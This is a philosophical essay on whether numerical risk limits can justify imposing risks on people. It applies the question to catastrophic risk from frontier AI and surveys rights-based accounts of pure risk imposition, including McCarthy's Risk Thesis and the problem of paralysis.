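# Rights, Consent and Numerical Limits on Imposed Risk

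## Numerical limits on imposed risk and the objection to them

The ethics of imposed risk concerns when one person or organisation may expose others to a chance of harm. It overlaps with safety regulation, where officials commonly estimate the probability of a harm and accept the risk if that probability is low enough. Many philosophers doubt that a low probability alone can justify imposing a risk. They think people have a right not to be put at risk by others, and that exposing them to risk normally requires their consent or a good justification. Most of the literature is about cars, factories and reactors, but the question now also arises for artificial intelligence, because some people who build the most capable systems think there is a substantial chance of a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

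Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, starts from an example in which a taxi carrying a passenger and two close relatives approaches a drawbridge that is beginning to lift. The driver asks whether to jump the gap. The passenger works out that the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car, and says no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release the AI model GPT-5. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability that such a release would end in catastrophe, and both the possible benefits and the possible losses were far larger than in the taxi example. The driver also asked his passengers, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned.

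Häggström thinks each of these differences strengthens Altman's duty of restraint. That is debatable for the higher stakes, since the possible benefits grow along with the possible harms, but the lack of permission is a separate objection. A driver who jumped the bridge without asking would seem to wrong his passengers even if the chance of killing them were well below one in a hundred. The objection becomes absurd when the risk is small enough. Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing him, because he runs greater risks whenever he crosses a street. This suggests that there is a limit somewhere between the two figures, and safety regulators have set such limits for decades.

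### Risk limits in safety regulation

A risk limit is a stated probability of harm below which a regulator or a company treats a risk as acceptable. In the simplest case, an analyst estimates the yearly probability that a plant will kill a given person who lives nearby. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the regulator requires the operator to make the plant safer or close it.

The best-known limits come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the United Kingdom's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Risks in the middle are tolerable if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable, and risks at the bottom are broadly acceptable. The top region begins at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers, and at 1 in 10,000 for members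 of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". The bottom region begins at 1 in a million a year for both groups. HSE defends the 1 in a million figure by comparing it with the background risk of death, about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime, and with risks that people accept for the sake of gas, electricity or air travel. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from the use of gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million. A separate criterion covers accidents that kill many people at once.

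These figures are still in use. HSE announced in June 2025 that it was republishing the framework as web pages and did not intend to change its principles. For sites that handle dangerous chemicals, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* tells inspectors that an operator must reduce any risk above the upper limit "almost irrespective of cost".

The regulator, HSE, treats the numbers as guidelines rather than a complete test. It says the upper limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much better, and it expects operators to reduce even a broadly acceptable risk where they reasonably can. The upper limit rests on the premise that all individuals have "unconditional rights to certain levels of protection", and weighing costs against benefits predominates only below that limit. The limits go back to Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station,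 which recommended that HSE publish tolerable levels of risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could express an opinion on them.

Behind a risk limit there is usually some arithmetic of expected harm: the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If each of 60 million people runs a one-in-a-million risk of death in a year, the expected number of deaths is 60. Häggström does the same sum for an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive:

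10⁻⁶ × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths.

Häggström calls that "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the upper limit for the British public, there would be 800,000 expected deaths. He takes such results seriously but does not think they prove the risk impermissible, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses. The total also depends on who is counted. With Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people in place of the present population, the same one-in-a-million chance yields ten billion expected deaths.

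The arithmetic also adds up harms without regard to who bears them, a weakness that matters more for a theory of rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), by Sven Ove Hansson, compares exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so minimising expected deaths means imposing the 0.9 risk on one person. A cap on individual risk, such as the British one, is partly a safeguard against such results.

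### Proposed limits for catastrophic AI risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) was an early and influential discussion of risk limits for advanced AI. It contrasted these limits, which it called risk thresholds, with capability thresholds, the levels of ability beyond which developers consider a system too dangerous without further safeguards. A capability threshold might concern whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, while a risk threshold concerns how likely it is that people will be hurt. Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds more principled, but their illustration was only a template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

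Other industries have set specific numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation rule that the probability of failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, much of the recent work is about how to set a limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025), for instance, calls for standardised scales of severity and warns that a society might tolerate different risks if it measured quality of life instead of lives lost. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set the limits alone, but the survey's report added that it remained unclear what specific values would be appropriate.

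Some individuals have proposed specific figures. In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept in exchange for continued AI development, and gave his own as 2%. According to Häggström, his reason was that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, reasons from nuclear safety. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he takes one in ten million a year as an acceptable chance of a reactor meltdown and infers that the acceptable chance of extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Aaronson's figure is at least two million times Russell's. Russell has since urged governments, in an interview with NDTV, to "set acceptable levels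 of risk for each type of consequence".

Part of the gap may come from the units. Russell's analogy uses a yearly risk, while Aaronson's figure covers the whole effort to build advanced AI. Companies decide one release at a time, and Häggström points out that the risk accumulates if each company applies a 2% limit to each model separately. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 35 releases at that limit is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. A risk limit therefore has to specify the period or set of actions it covers, as the aviation rule does by setting its limit per flight-hour.

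*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve AI developers' policies for managing catastrophic risk and found that none stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if it cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI gave a figure of more than one hundred deaths for misuse but defined no tolerance for losing control of a system. None of the twelve documented a process for setting a tolerance, and their scores for seeking outside guidance or public input were almost all zero.

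Developers revise these documents, so the finding applies to the versions in force in late 2025. The general picture had not changed by April 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues reported that developers most often use capability thresholds to decide what is acceptable. They listed tying those decisions to actual harm as an open problem. They also noted that many companies measure only the risk a model adds to some baseline, which may be a competitor's model. If the baseline keeps moving, the total risk can grow while each addition looks small.

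The debate over AI extinction risk reached a wide public in September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported probabilities of catastrophe of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* attributes estimates of 25% to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 20% to Elon Musk and 10% to Google's Sundar Pichai. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that Russell accuses AI firms of playing "Russian roulette". One bullet in six chambers is a risk of about 17%, which is within the range of the executives' estimates.

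These estimates are personal judgements, often given in interviews, and they rarely come with a time period or an exact definition of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) more systematically polled 272 experts and found that they placed substantial probability on catastrophic outcomes, although its severity scale covered economic and institutional damage as well as deaths. Even if these estimates are much too high, the risk would still far exceed any limit borrowed from other industries. Russell says that present systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a risk of about 0.1%. The executives' estimates of 10 to 25% would exceed his limit by a factor of ten million or more.

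On these estimates, the risk from AI development exceeds any conventional limit. The philosophical question is what would follow if a developer reduced the probability to Russell's figure.

### The objection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five technical senses of "risk", among them the probability of an unwanted event and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. Philosophers mostly use the word more loosely, for a situation in which something bad may or may not happen, and this section uses that sense. An *imposed risk* is a risk that one party's action creates for another. A *pure risk imposition* is an imposed risk that causes no harm, as when the taxi driver jumps the bridge without asking and the taxi lands safely.

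A *right* is a claim that one person holds against others, who owe it to that person to act, or not to act, in a certain way. The right at issue here is *defeasible*, meaning that a strong enough justification can override it. Anyone who acts against a right *infringes* it, and anyone who does so without sufficient justification *violates* it. If pedestrians have a right not to be endangered, an ambulance driver who runs a red light with a dying patient on board infringes that right, perhaps justifiably, while someone who runs the light for fun violates it.

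The objection to relying on risk limits can then be put in four steps.

1. People have a defeasible right that others not impose risks of serious harm on them.
2. Only certain things defeat that right: the consent of the person exposed, a fair exchange of risks and benefits in which that person shares, or some other justification owed to him or her.
3. A low probability of harm is none of these things.
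4. Therefore, the fact that a risk falls below a risk limit does not by itself justify imposing it.

The conclusion is only that a low probability does not by itself justify imposing a risk. A developer who had proved that its system had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone would still have to explain who had agreed to the risk, or what the people exposed to it were getting in return. The risk may still be permissible, and its probability remains important, because a smaller risk is easier to justify to the person who bears it and easier to offset with a benefit.

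British safety regulation survives the objection fairly well, because its numerical limits were never meant to justify a risk on their own. HSE describes tolerable risks as ones people put up with "in order to secure benefits", and says that the boundaries should come out of deliberation that reflects the preferences of those with a stake. One can read its limits as a summary of what people have been willing to accept in exchange for electricity and jobs. A limit for AI is much harder to read that way if it was copied from the nuclear industry without the consultation, the inspections or the shared benefit. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues, in relation to European AI law, that setting a level of acceptable risk is a choice between values and that whoever makes it needs democratic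 legitimacy.

A defender of risk limits can dispute step 3 by arguing that each person has been given a good justification if the risk imposed on them is lower than the risks people run every day without a thought. This reply needs an argument that what holds for risks people choose for themselves also holds for risks others choose for them. Step 1 is more vulnerable. If the right covers every risk, however slight, then anyone who drives a car infringes the rights of everybody in town, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that so strict a right would make society impossible. Step 1 also assumes that the passenger whose taxi landed safely had a right against the jump, even though he has lost nothing he can point to.

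## Whether a risk wrongs someone who is never harmed

The passenger in the taxi knew about the jump and had refused it. To test whether risk alone can wrong a person, philosophers use an example in which the victim knows nothing about the risk. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes a man who is asleep when someone puts a bullet into one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at his head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the man does not wake. With six chambers, his chance of dying was one in six. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, makes the shooter a housemate who does this only once. If the victim heard about it the next morning, he might buy a lock or move out. His fear and trouble would be real harms, but they would come from learning what happened, so in the pure case he never finds out.

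Smith thinks the shooter infringed one of the sleeper's rights, and he gives three signs of this. The sleeper, or anyone who walked in, could legitimately have used even extreme force to stop the shot. It would be fair to punish the shooter. And the shooter could not justify the shot by how much he enjoyed the game. These are signs of a right because many theorists hold that rights make defence and punishment legitimate and rule out some justifications altogether, such as mere pleasure.

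Smith treats the signs as defeasible evidence, and they have other possible explanations. A rescuer cannot know that the chamber is empty, so the permission to use force might come from the sleeper's right not to be killed. A state might punish recklessness to deter it, without supposing that the sleeper has any complaint. In separate work on harmless wrongs, Bowen argues that the victim would probably feel wronged if he found out. This reaction is harder to explain away, because it makes the complaint his and not just the state's.

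### Risk as a harm

The simplest explanation of the complaint would be that the risk itself harmed him. This would also be convenient, because a shot that does no harm doesn't easily fit rules that depend on harm. As Bowen points out, John Stuart Mill allowed society to restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others, many theories grade the importance of a right by the harm its infringement would do, and defensive force has to be proportionate to the harm it averts.

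The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that risk is a harm. People prefer not to be at risk, so putting them at risk frustrates that preference and leaves them worse off even if nothing else happens. This applies even to someone who is asleep, because he still has his preferences and others can frustrate them without his noticing.

Stephen Perry, also a legal philosopher, denies that risk is a harm, although he supports a right against it. One of his objections is that people can prefer almost anything, including a risky situation to a safe one. On Finkelstein's view, a sleeper who loved danger would therefore have suffered no harm. Finkelstein could appeal instead to what the sleeper would prefer if he knew all the facts, but then he would know that the chamber was empty and have nothing to fear. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can avoid this problem by counting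 only what the sleeper could have known before the shot.

Bowen rejects her account for a different reason. Suppose a man wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. If the snow comes but he never skis, he has gained nothing from it. Most people likewise want to avoid risk only to avoid injury, and the sleeper did avoid injury. A few may dislike risk for its own sake, and Bowen allows that risk might harm them. But if harm explained the wrong, the shooter would have wronged a sleeper with this unusual preference but not an ordinary one.

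Treating a risk as a harm in proportion to its probability also gives odd totals. Bowen imagines two people who run risks of one half and one quarter of the same electric shock, which counts as 100 units of harm. On this view, they suffer 50 and 25 units from the risk alone. If both then receive the shock, their totals are 150 and 125, although the same thing has happened to each of them. Finkelstein answers that the harm of the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so both end at 100. But then the shock itself makes the first person worse off by 50 and the second by 75, so it does less harm to the person who was more likely to receive it.

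These objections seem strong enough to put the burden of proof on Finkelstein's side. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou (2024) offers a new defence of the view that unwanted risks can harm, while acknowledging that it is widely unpopular.

### Risk as a loss of options

John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that the loss is to the victim's autonomy. He borrows Joseph Raz's idea that people lead autonomous lives only if they have an adequate range of worthwhile options. Someone who lays a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps in it or knows about it. Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk takes away safe options in the same way, and that this sets back the victim's interests even without physical damage.

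The comparison works best for hazards that stay in one place, such as a contaminated well, which close off something people might have used. It is less convincing for the sleeper. He was not choosing anything when the shooter pulled the trigger, and he woke with all his later choices intact. Death would have taken those choices away, but as Bowen says, that means only that the shooter risked limiting the sleeper's autonomy. Oberdiek could reply that the sleeper had chosen to sleep in that room and that the shooter made the choice unsafe. Bowen concedes that the shooter may have made this one choice worse. Still, losing a safe place to sleep for a few seconds would hardly justify extreme force.

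Oberdiek's account also has difficulty with babies and people in the last stages of Alzheimer's disease, who make no autonomous choices that a risk could spoil. Playing Russian roulette with either is plainly as serious as playing it with a healthy adult. The account may identify one thing that is bad about some risks, but it does not explain what is wrong with playing Russian roulette with someone. *What's Wrong with Risk?* (Parr and Slavny 2019) likewise objects both to treating pure risks as harms and to explaining their wrongness by lost autonomy.

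### Which probability matters

Whether the sleeper's risk is one in six, as assumed so far, depends on the kind of probability meant. An *objective chance* is a feature of the world that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Writers on risk usually identify it with a frequency, as when one spin in six leaves the bullet under the hammer. An agent's *degree of belief* is how likely the agent thinks the harm is. An *evidence-relative probability* is how likely the available evidence makes the harm, whatever the agent believes.

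*Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (Rowe, 2021) argues that neither beliefs nor chances can harm anyone. In one of its two examples, Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who has not noticed her. She reasonably believes that it holds one live round and that she has a one in six chance of killing him, but the round is a blank, so the real chance is zero. Rowe concludes that this risk cannot set back Adam's interests, because it exists only in Beth's mind, though he still thinks that Beth wrongs Adam. He directs the argument about harm at Oberdiek, who measures risk largely by the evidence a reasonable person would have.

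In the other example there is a real chance. Beth has connected a loaded gun to a lottery machine with twenty balls, and it will shoot Adam if ball 13 comes out. Rowe asks when the risk begins to harm him. It can't harm him before the machine starts, because there is no risk yet, or when a ball comes out, because the outcome is then settled. That leaves only the time while the balls are tumbling. But suppose a perfect predictor, who knows every prior cause, foresees that ball 13 will stay in the machine. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew of the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk. Rowe argues that if the risk were itself a harm, it would be worth paying to remove.

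Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, answers by redefining objective probability as the best judgement anyone could make given all the relevant facts. Those facts are independent of anyone's mind, just as a high temperature can make running unsafe for someone whether or not she knows about it. If a perfect prediction is possible, the probability of ball 13 was zero and Adam ran no risk, so Rowe's example proves nothing. If no such prediction is possible, Adam ran a real risk, and Beth harmed him as soon as she started the machine.

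The answer is consistent, but it implies that the sleeper's risk was brief and may never have existed. Once the cylinder stops, the bullet's position is fixed, and anyone who knew it would put the chance of death at 0 or 1, in this case 0. The risk must therefore have existed only while the cylinder was spinning. If the laws of nature had already determined where it would stop, and someone could in principle have worked it out, there was no risk then either. By the same reasoning, every gamble that turned out to be harmless would count as a safe act. Bowen notes that anyone who says a death proves the risk was really 1 must also say that survival proves it was really 0.

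Frequencies only seem to avoid this problem, because a frequency depends on which class of spins one counts, and nothing about the gun determines the right class. One in six of all spins ends on the bullet, even if physics determines each of them. But in a deterministic world, if one counts only spins with exactly this push and starting position, either none or all of them do.

Objective chance is also of little use to someone deciding what to do because, as Rowe says, agents usually have no access to it. The agent's own belief is a poor substitute, since by that measure a shooter convinced he was too lucky ever to kill anyone would impose no risk. Evidence-relative probability is a better measure. It gives one in six for the sleeper, before and after the shot, and one in six for Adam despite the blank. Smith also favours an evidential reading, and Oberdiek adds that the risk should be described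 in terms justifiable to both the person imposing it and the person exposed, so that the imposer cannot play it down.

### Risks without a record of accidents

The choice between these probabilities matters in practice when there is no record from which to calculate a frequency. HSE could estimate the risk of death from gas because people had used gas for a long time and some had died of it. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. One could count catastrophes among all software releases or among all dangerous new technologies, but the two frequencies would be very different. A developer could therefore say that its system imposed no known risk on anyone if only frequencies counted, while relying only on beliefs would make the risk depend on which executive's beliefs were used.

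Evidence can support a judgement of risk without a known frequency, although the judgement may be a wide range. This evidence includes test results, earlier failures and arguments about how a system might behave. It should also include what a reasonable developer would have gathered, because otherwise a company could lower the risk it imposes by skipping tests. The judgement should also account for the chance that the analysts are wrong. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues that, for a non-expert, the possibility of expert error may be the largest part of the risk from a complex technology. If a safety analysis has even a one in a thousand chance of containing a mistake that invalidates it, its conclusion that the risk is one in a billion is a poor guide to the danger people face.

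Smith has proposed another measure of risk that needs no frequencies. He asks how abnormal the harm would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. If a toaster starts a fire that kills a neighbour, the fire needs a special explanation, such as faulty wiring. If a man dies playing Russian roulette, the rules of the game are enough to explain his death. For AI, the test would be whether a catastrophe would need an explanation beyond the nature of the system itself. People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe will probably disagree about that too.

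On the evidential reading, at least, a developer whose system turns out to be harmless may still have imposed a serious risk, just as the shooter did even though the chamber was empty.

### A wrong without a harm

Evidence-relative probability suits a right meant to guide conduct, but it makes risk look even less like a harm, because the shooter's evidence does nothing to the sleeper's body or plans. Placani tries to keep the connection with harm by arguing that intentionally imposing a risk on someone without their consent sets back their interest in dignity. Rowe replies that Beth's shot is an affront to Adam's dignity even though the round is a blank, so the affront comes from her conduct and not from any chance of death. Bowen thinks that gambling with the sleeper's life is disrespectful because the shooter had a duty to him not to do it, so the disrespect cannot be the source of that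 duty.

It is simpler to say that the shooter wronged the sleeper without harming him. The sleeper's interest in staying alive is weighty enough to give others a duty not to gamble with his life, and that duty applies when they act, before anyone knows the outcome. This answers some philosophers' objection that rights exist to protect people's interests and the sleeper's interests were not set back. The explanation requires no separate interest in freedom from risk, and it also covers the baby, who has as much interest in staying alive as anyone.

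Giving up the claim that risk is a harm weakens the victim's position. Rowe believes that a pure risk imposition is less wrong than it would be if risk were a harm, and that victims may have no claim to compensation if compensation requires harm. David McCarthy, who defends a right against all imposed risks, argues that people can be liable for a risk even when it harms nobody. That dispute is about what the shooter owes afterwards. The right against risk depends on the more modest claim that he needed a justification before exposing the sleeper to the shot, whether or not the exposure counts as a harm, and his own amusement did not justify it.

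## The right not to be put at risk and the problem of paralysis

The sleeper had a one in six chance of dying, but most imposed risks are far smaller. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a risk of death someone could impose on a man and still violate his rights, assuming that killing him would violate them.

On the simplest view, imposing any probability of harm on someone infringes their rights. Every driver would then infringe the rights of everybody in town, and people who stay at home could infringe rights too. In Smith's toaster example, a man who makes toast has some chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills his neighbour.

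If rights are also *absolute*, meaning that nothing can justify infringing them, then the driver, the man making toast and anyone who lights a gas stove in a block of flats all do something forbidden. A right against all risk would forbid almost every ordinary act, which is known as the *problem of paralysis*. The problem was acute for Nozick because he treated rights as close to absolute. He considered banning all risky acts, which would be paralysis, and allowing them on condition that people compensate anyone they harm. Taken on its own, the second policy would let a rich man play Russian roulette with strangers as long as he could pay the compensation.

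### The pessimists

Several philosophers concluded that theories of rights cannot deal adequately with risk. Peter Railton, writing about pollution in 1985, thought that theories in the tradition of John Locke, which give people natural rights over their bodies and property, might be unable to explain which risks are permissible. Dennis McKerlie reached a similar conclusion in 1986. Because a theory of rights considers each person's claim separately, it seems to imply that a risk should be spread so thinly that nobody bears enough of it to complain, even if somebody is then likely to die. *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a Stockholm University research plan, reports that McKerlie saw only one remedy, giving rights to groups. Doing so would abandon the individualism that makes rights attractive.

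Judith Jarvis Thomson, a leading theorist of rights, doubted that people have a right not to be put at any risk. Such a right would turn trivial acts into infringements and create an unreasonable number of rights. Limiting it to high risks would require a line between high and low risk, which she thought would be vague.

One could respond by giving up the right and asking only whether each risky act is permissible, as much recent work does. But as Stockholm University points out, knowing that an act is permissible does not settle whether the person exposed had a right against it. Whether he had that right affects whether he may defend himself or claim compensation. A theory of rights that could not deal with risk would therefore fail to answer the kind of question it is meant to answer.

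### McCarthy's defence

McCarthy (1997) gives the fullest reply to the pessimists in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*. He defends the *Risk Thesis*, the claim that people have a right that others not impose any risk of harm on them, however small. He accepts that drivers infringe pedestrians' rights but denies that this makes driving wrong.

His argument begins with a man who suddenly needs a small amount of a drug to save his life, and whose neighbour, away on holiday, has plenty of it. The man may clearly take what he needs, even though the neighbour owns the drug and has a right that he leave it alone. So at least one right is not absolute.

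A believer in absolute rights could say that the neighbour only had a right that nobody take the drug *impermissibly*. McCarthy thinks this makes the right useless, since one would have to know whether taking the drug was permissible before knowing whether the neighbour had a right against it. The believer could instead write an exception for emergencies into the right. But the man who took the drug owes his neighbour a replacement or money, which would be hard to explain if the neighbour's right had lapsed in the emergency. Following Thomson, McCarthy concludes that the neighbour still had the right and that the man permissibly infringed it.

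Saving a life justified infringing the neighbour's right by taking the drug, but a small pleasure, such as a glass of wine, would not have. The man also could not have taken it if the neighbour had needed it to save her own life. McCarthy concludes, again following Thomson, that an infringement is permissible if the good that comes of it sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. The good must be greater than the burden, and probably much greater. He leaves open whether at least one person must gain more than the right-holder loses, and whether preventing harm counts for more than providing other benefits.

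To apply the rule to risk, he needs a measure of the burden that a risk places on someone. He takes one from decision theory and multiplies the size of the harm by its probability. If a harm of 100 units has a probability of 0.01, the burden is the same as that of a 10-unit harm with a probability of 0.1, or of a 1-unit harm that is certain:

0.01 × 100 = 0.1 × 10 = 1 × 1 = 1 unit.

Burdens from different harms add up. A 0.1 chance of a 10-unit harm plus a 0.1 chance of a 20-unit harm is a burden of 3 units, the same as a 0.1 chance of a 30-unit harm.

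The right not to be put at risk is the same in every case, but the good needed to override it grows with the risk. If, for illustration, death counts as a burden of a million units, then driving past someone and imposing a one in ten million risk of death is a burden of a tenth of a unit, which an ordinary errand could easily outweigh. Speeding imposes a larger burden and normally does too little good to justify it, although it might be permissible on the way to hospital with a critically injured passenger. Russian roulette with six chambers imposes a burden of about 167,000 units. Most ordinary acts do enough good to justify the tiny risks they impose, so the right does not lead to paralysis.

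McCarthy adds that some burdens may be so great that no amount of good could justify imposing them. His example is exposing someone to high levels of radiation without consent, leaving aside cases such as self-defence. But if no good could outweigh death, its weight would in effect be infinite, and a millionth of an infinite weight is still infinite. Every drive to the shops would then be forbidden again. To avoid this, McCarthy has to give death a finite weight and apply the limit to a harm's weight multiplied by its probability, so that even a terrible harm can fall below the limit if it is unlikely enough.

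The multiplication is also open to question. A research plan from Stockholm University objects that it ignores how people themselves feel about risk. A cautious person may care far more about a small chance of a grave harm than the multiplication implies, and if rights protect people's interests, her right against that risk should perhaps be stronger. But, as the plan acknowledges, a driver would then need to know how cautious each pedestrian was, and someone with an intense interest in a trivial thing might acquire a strong right to it. McCarthy's measure is cruder, but drivers can use it without knowing each pedestrian's attitude to risk.

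McCarthy's account does better with self-defence. In the case of the sleeper, the permission to stop the shooter by force was a sign that the shooter was infringing a right. McCarthy holds that force is permissible only against *impermissible* infringements, and only in proportion to the risk. On his account, making toast infringes a neighbour's right even though the neighbour may not use force to stop it, because the infringement is permissible.

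### Whether the Risk Thesis cheapens rights

Even if the Risk Thesis gives the right verdict about toast, its explanation may seem wrong. If the small pleasure one person gets from making toast is enough to justify infringing the neighbour's right, the right cannot be worth much. Fei Song and other critics call this the cheapening of rights. Smith points out that someone can agree with McCarthy about the drug and still reject his account of the toast, by holding that only serious reasons, such as saving a life, justify infringing a right.

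McCarthy anticipated part of this. He suspects that people dislike the idea of a trivial infringement because they still half believe that rights are absolute. He also thinks people take imposed risks too lightly, especially small risks imposed on many people, and that the Risk Thesis might correct this. On public respect for rights, he distinguishes the best philosophical theory from the best way to argue in public, so one can accept the thesis without accusing neighbours of infringing rights whenever they impose a trivial risk.

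That answers the worry about respect, but not Smith's point about what rights are. On a common view, rights rule out reasons such as the shooter's enjoyment altogether, whereas McCarthy treats enjoyment as a legitimate reason that is too weak in this case. If everybody's pleasure could be added up, a large enough audience might then justify the risk. McCarthy could block this by adopting the condition he left open, that at least one person must gain more than the victim loses, since no spectator enjoys a show that much. Even so, the sleeper would be safe only because each spectator's pleasure was too small, when it seems that their pleasure should not have counted at all.

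Song's solution is to confine the right to high risks, so that making toast does not infringe it. This is a version of the *High Risk Thesis*, the claim that the right covers only risks above some probability, and it has its own problems.

### Whether compensation brings paralysis back

McCarthy's argument about the drug depended on a link between infringing a right and owing compensation. If the link holds generally, and every imposed risk infringes a right, then every driver owes compensation to every pedestrian. Thomson thought this a good reason to reject the Risk Thesis, because people hardly ever owe compensation for a risk that did no harm.

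McCarthy replies that there are two ways to compensate someone for a risk. Suppose a builder exposes a neighbour to a one in ten chance of losing $100. Under what McCarthy calls the Direct Payment Rule, the builder pays her $10 at once, whether or not she suffers the loss. Under what he calls the Natural Lottery Rule, the builder guarantees to pay her $100 if she suffers the loss, and otherwise pays nothing. The guarantee leaves her no worse off in either case, so McCarthy holds that it fully compensates her for the risk.

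The guarantee is much easier to follow than direct payment. If the chance of harm is one in ten thousand, direct payment would require ten thousand times as many transactions in the long run. The payer would also have to identify everyone he had exposed and work out each person's probability of harm, whereas under the guarantee he only has to find out whom he has harmed. McCarthy concludes that the Natural Lottery Rule governs most imposed risks, and that the Risk Thesis is therefore consistent with ordinary practice, in which people usually pay only when harm occurs.

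The philosopher Sune Holm objects that this proposal brings back the problem of paralysis. The toaster example shows why it might. Under the rule, a man who makes toast accepts liability for any fire that results, even if he bought a good toaster and watched it the whole time. He may be unable to pay for a burnt house, and if the neighbour dies he can't compensate her at all, so the guarantee is worthless to her against the most serious risk. If he is permitted to make toast only when he can honour the guarantee, he shouldn't make it.

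McCarthy could answer that the duty to pay arises after the act and does not determine whether the act was permissible. A man may take the drug to save his life even if he will never be able to afford a replacement. This avoids outright paralysis, but it leaves many infringements that nobody can compensate for. Insurance would help pay for the house, but it could not make up for the neighbour's death.

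A more radical reply would be to reject the link between infringement and compensation. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* argues that a person who infringes another's right does not automatically owe compensation for the resulting loss, partly because of the difficulties that arise when the infringer is blameless. A defender of the Risk Thesis who accepted this could say that careful drivers owe pedestrians nothing. But the same link supported the claim that the owner of the drug kept her right during the emergency, so the defender would need another argument for it.

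### The unforeseeable effects of ordinary acts

McCarthy's solution to the problem of paralysis assumes that the risks of ordinary life are small. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) deny this once the distant future is taken into account. They argue against any view, whether or not it appeals to rights, on which doing harm is worse than allowing it and reasons not to harm are stronger than reasons to benefit. Most *non-consequentialists*, who deny that the results of an act are all that matters morally, accept both claims.

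A drive to the supermarket slightly delays some people and speeds up others, and some of them will conceive a child that day. Even a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and so who is born. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act which alters 700,000 people's days in any way has probably changed a conception. A single trip may not change one, but it carries a significant risk of doing so. The new person will affect others, including when those people have children, and the changes spread through later generations.

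Some of these new people will kill someone while driving. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every 1,000 accidents are fatal. Other deaths will not happen because the driver who would have caused them was never born. Over the centuries, one shopping trip might cause thousands of deaths and prevent thousands of others, and the shopper has no reason to expect either number to be larger.

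For a consequentialist, the two possibilities may cancel out, although nobody can tell whether the trip was for the best. A non-consequentialist cannot treat them as equal. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of magical dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and the person who rolls them gains a dollar. On the usual non-consequentialist view, one should leave the dice alone. Suppose the reason against killing is twice as strong as the reason to save. With even chances, each roll has an expected value of

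½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½.

A thousand such effects add up to −500, and the benefit of the groceries is unlikely to outweigh that. The safest course is to do as little as possible, so that the agent allows any deaths rather than causing them. MacAskill and Mogensen find this absurd, so they think something in the usual non-consequentialist view must be wrong.

An obvious reply is that nobody is responsible for effects they could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foreseeable" means here. If it means known for certain, the reply would excuse reckless endangerment. It could instead mean having a probability above some fixed threshold. Against this, they describe a button that brings a modest benefit but has a chance just below the threshold of killing one person. Someone about to press it learns that it has the same chance of killing a million people instead. Surely he should reconsider,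 because whether a small probability matters also depends on the size of the harm.

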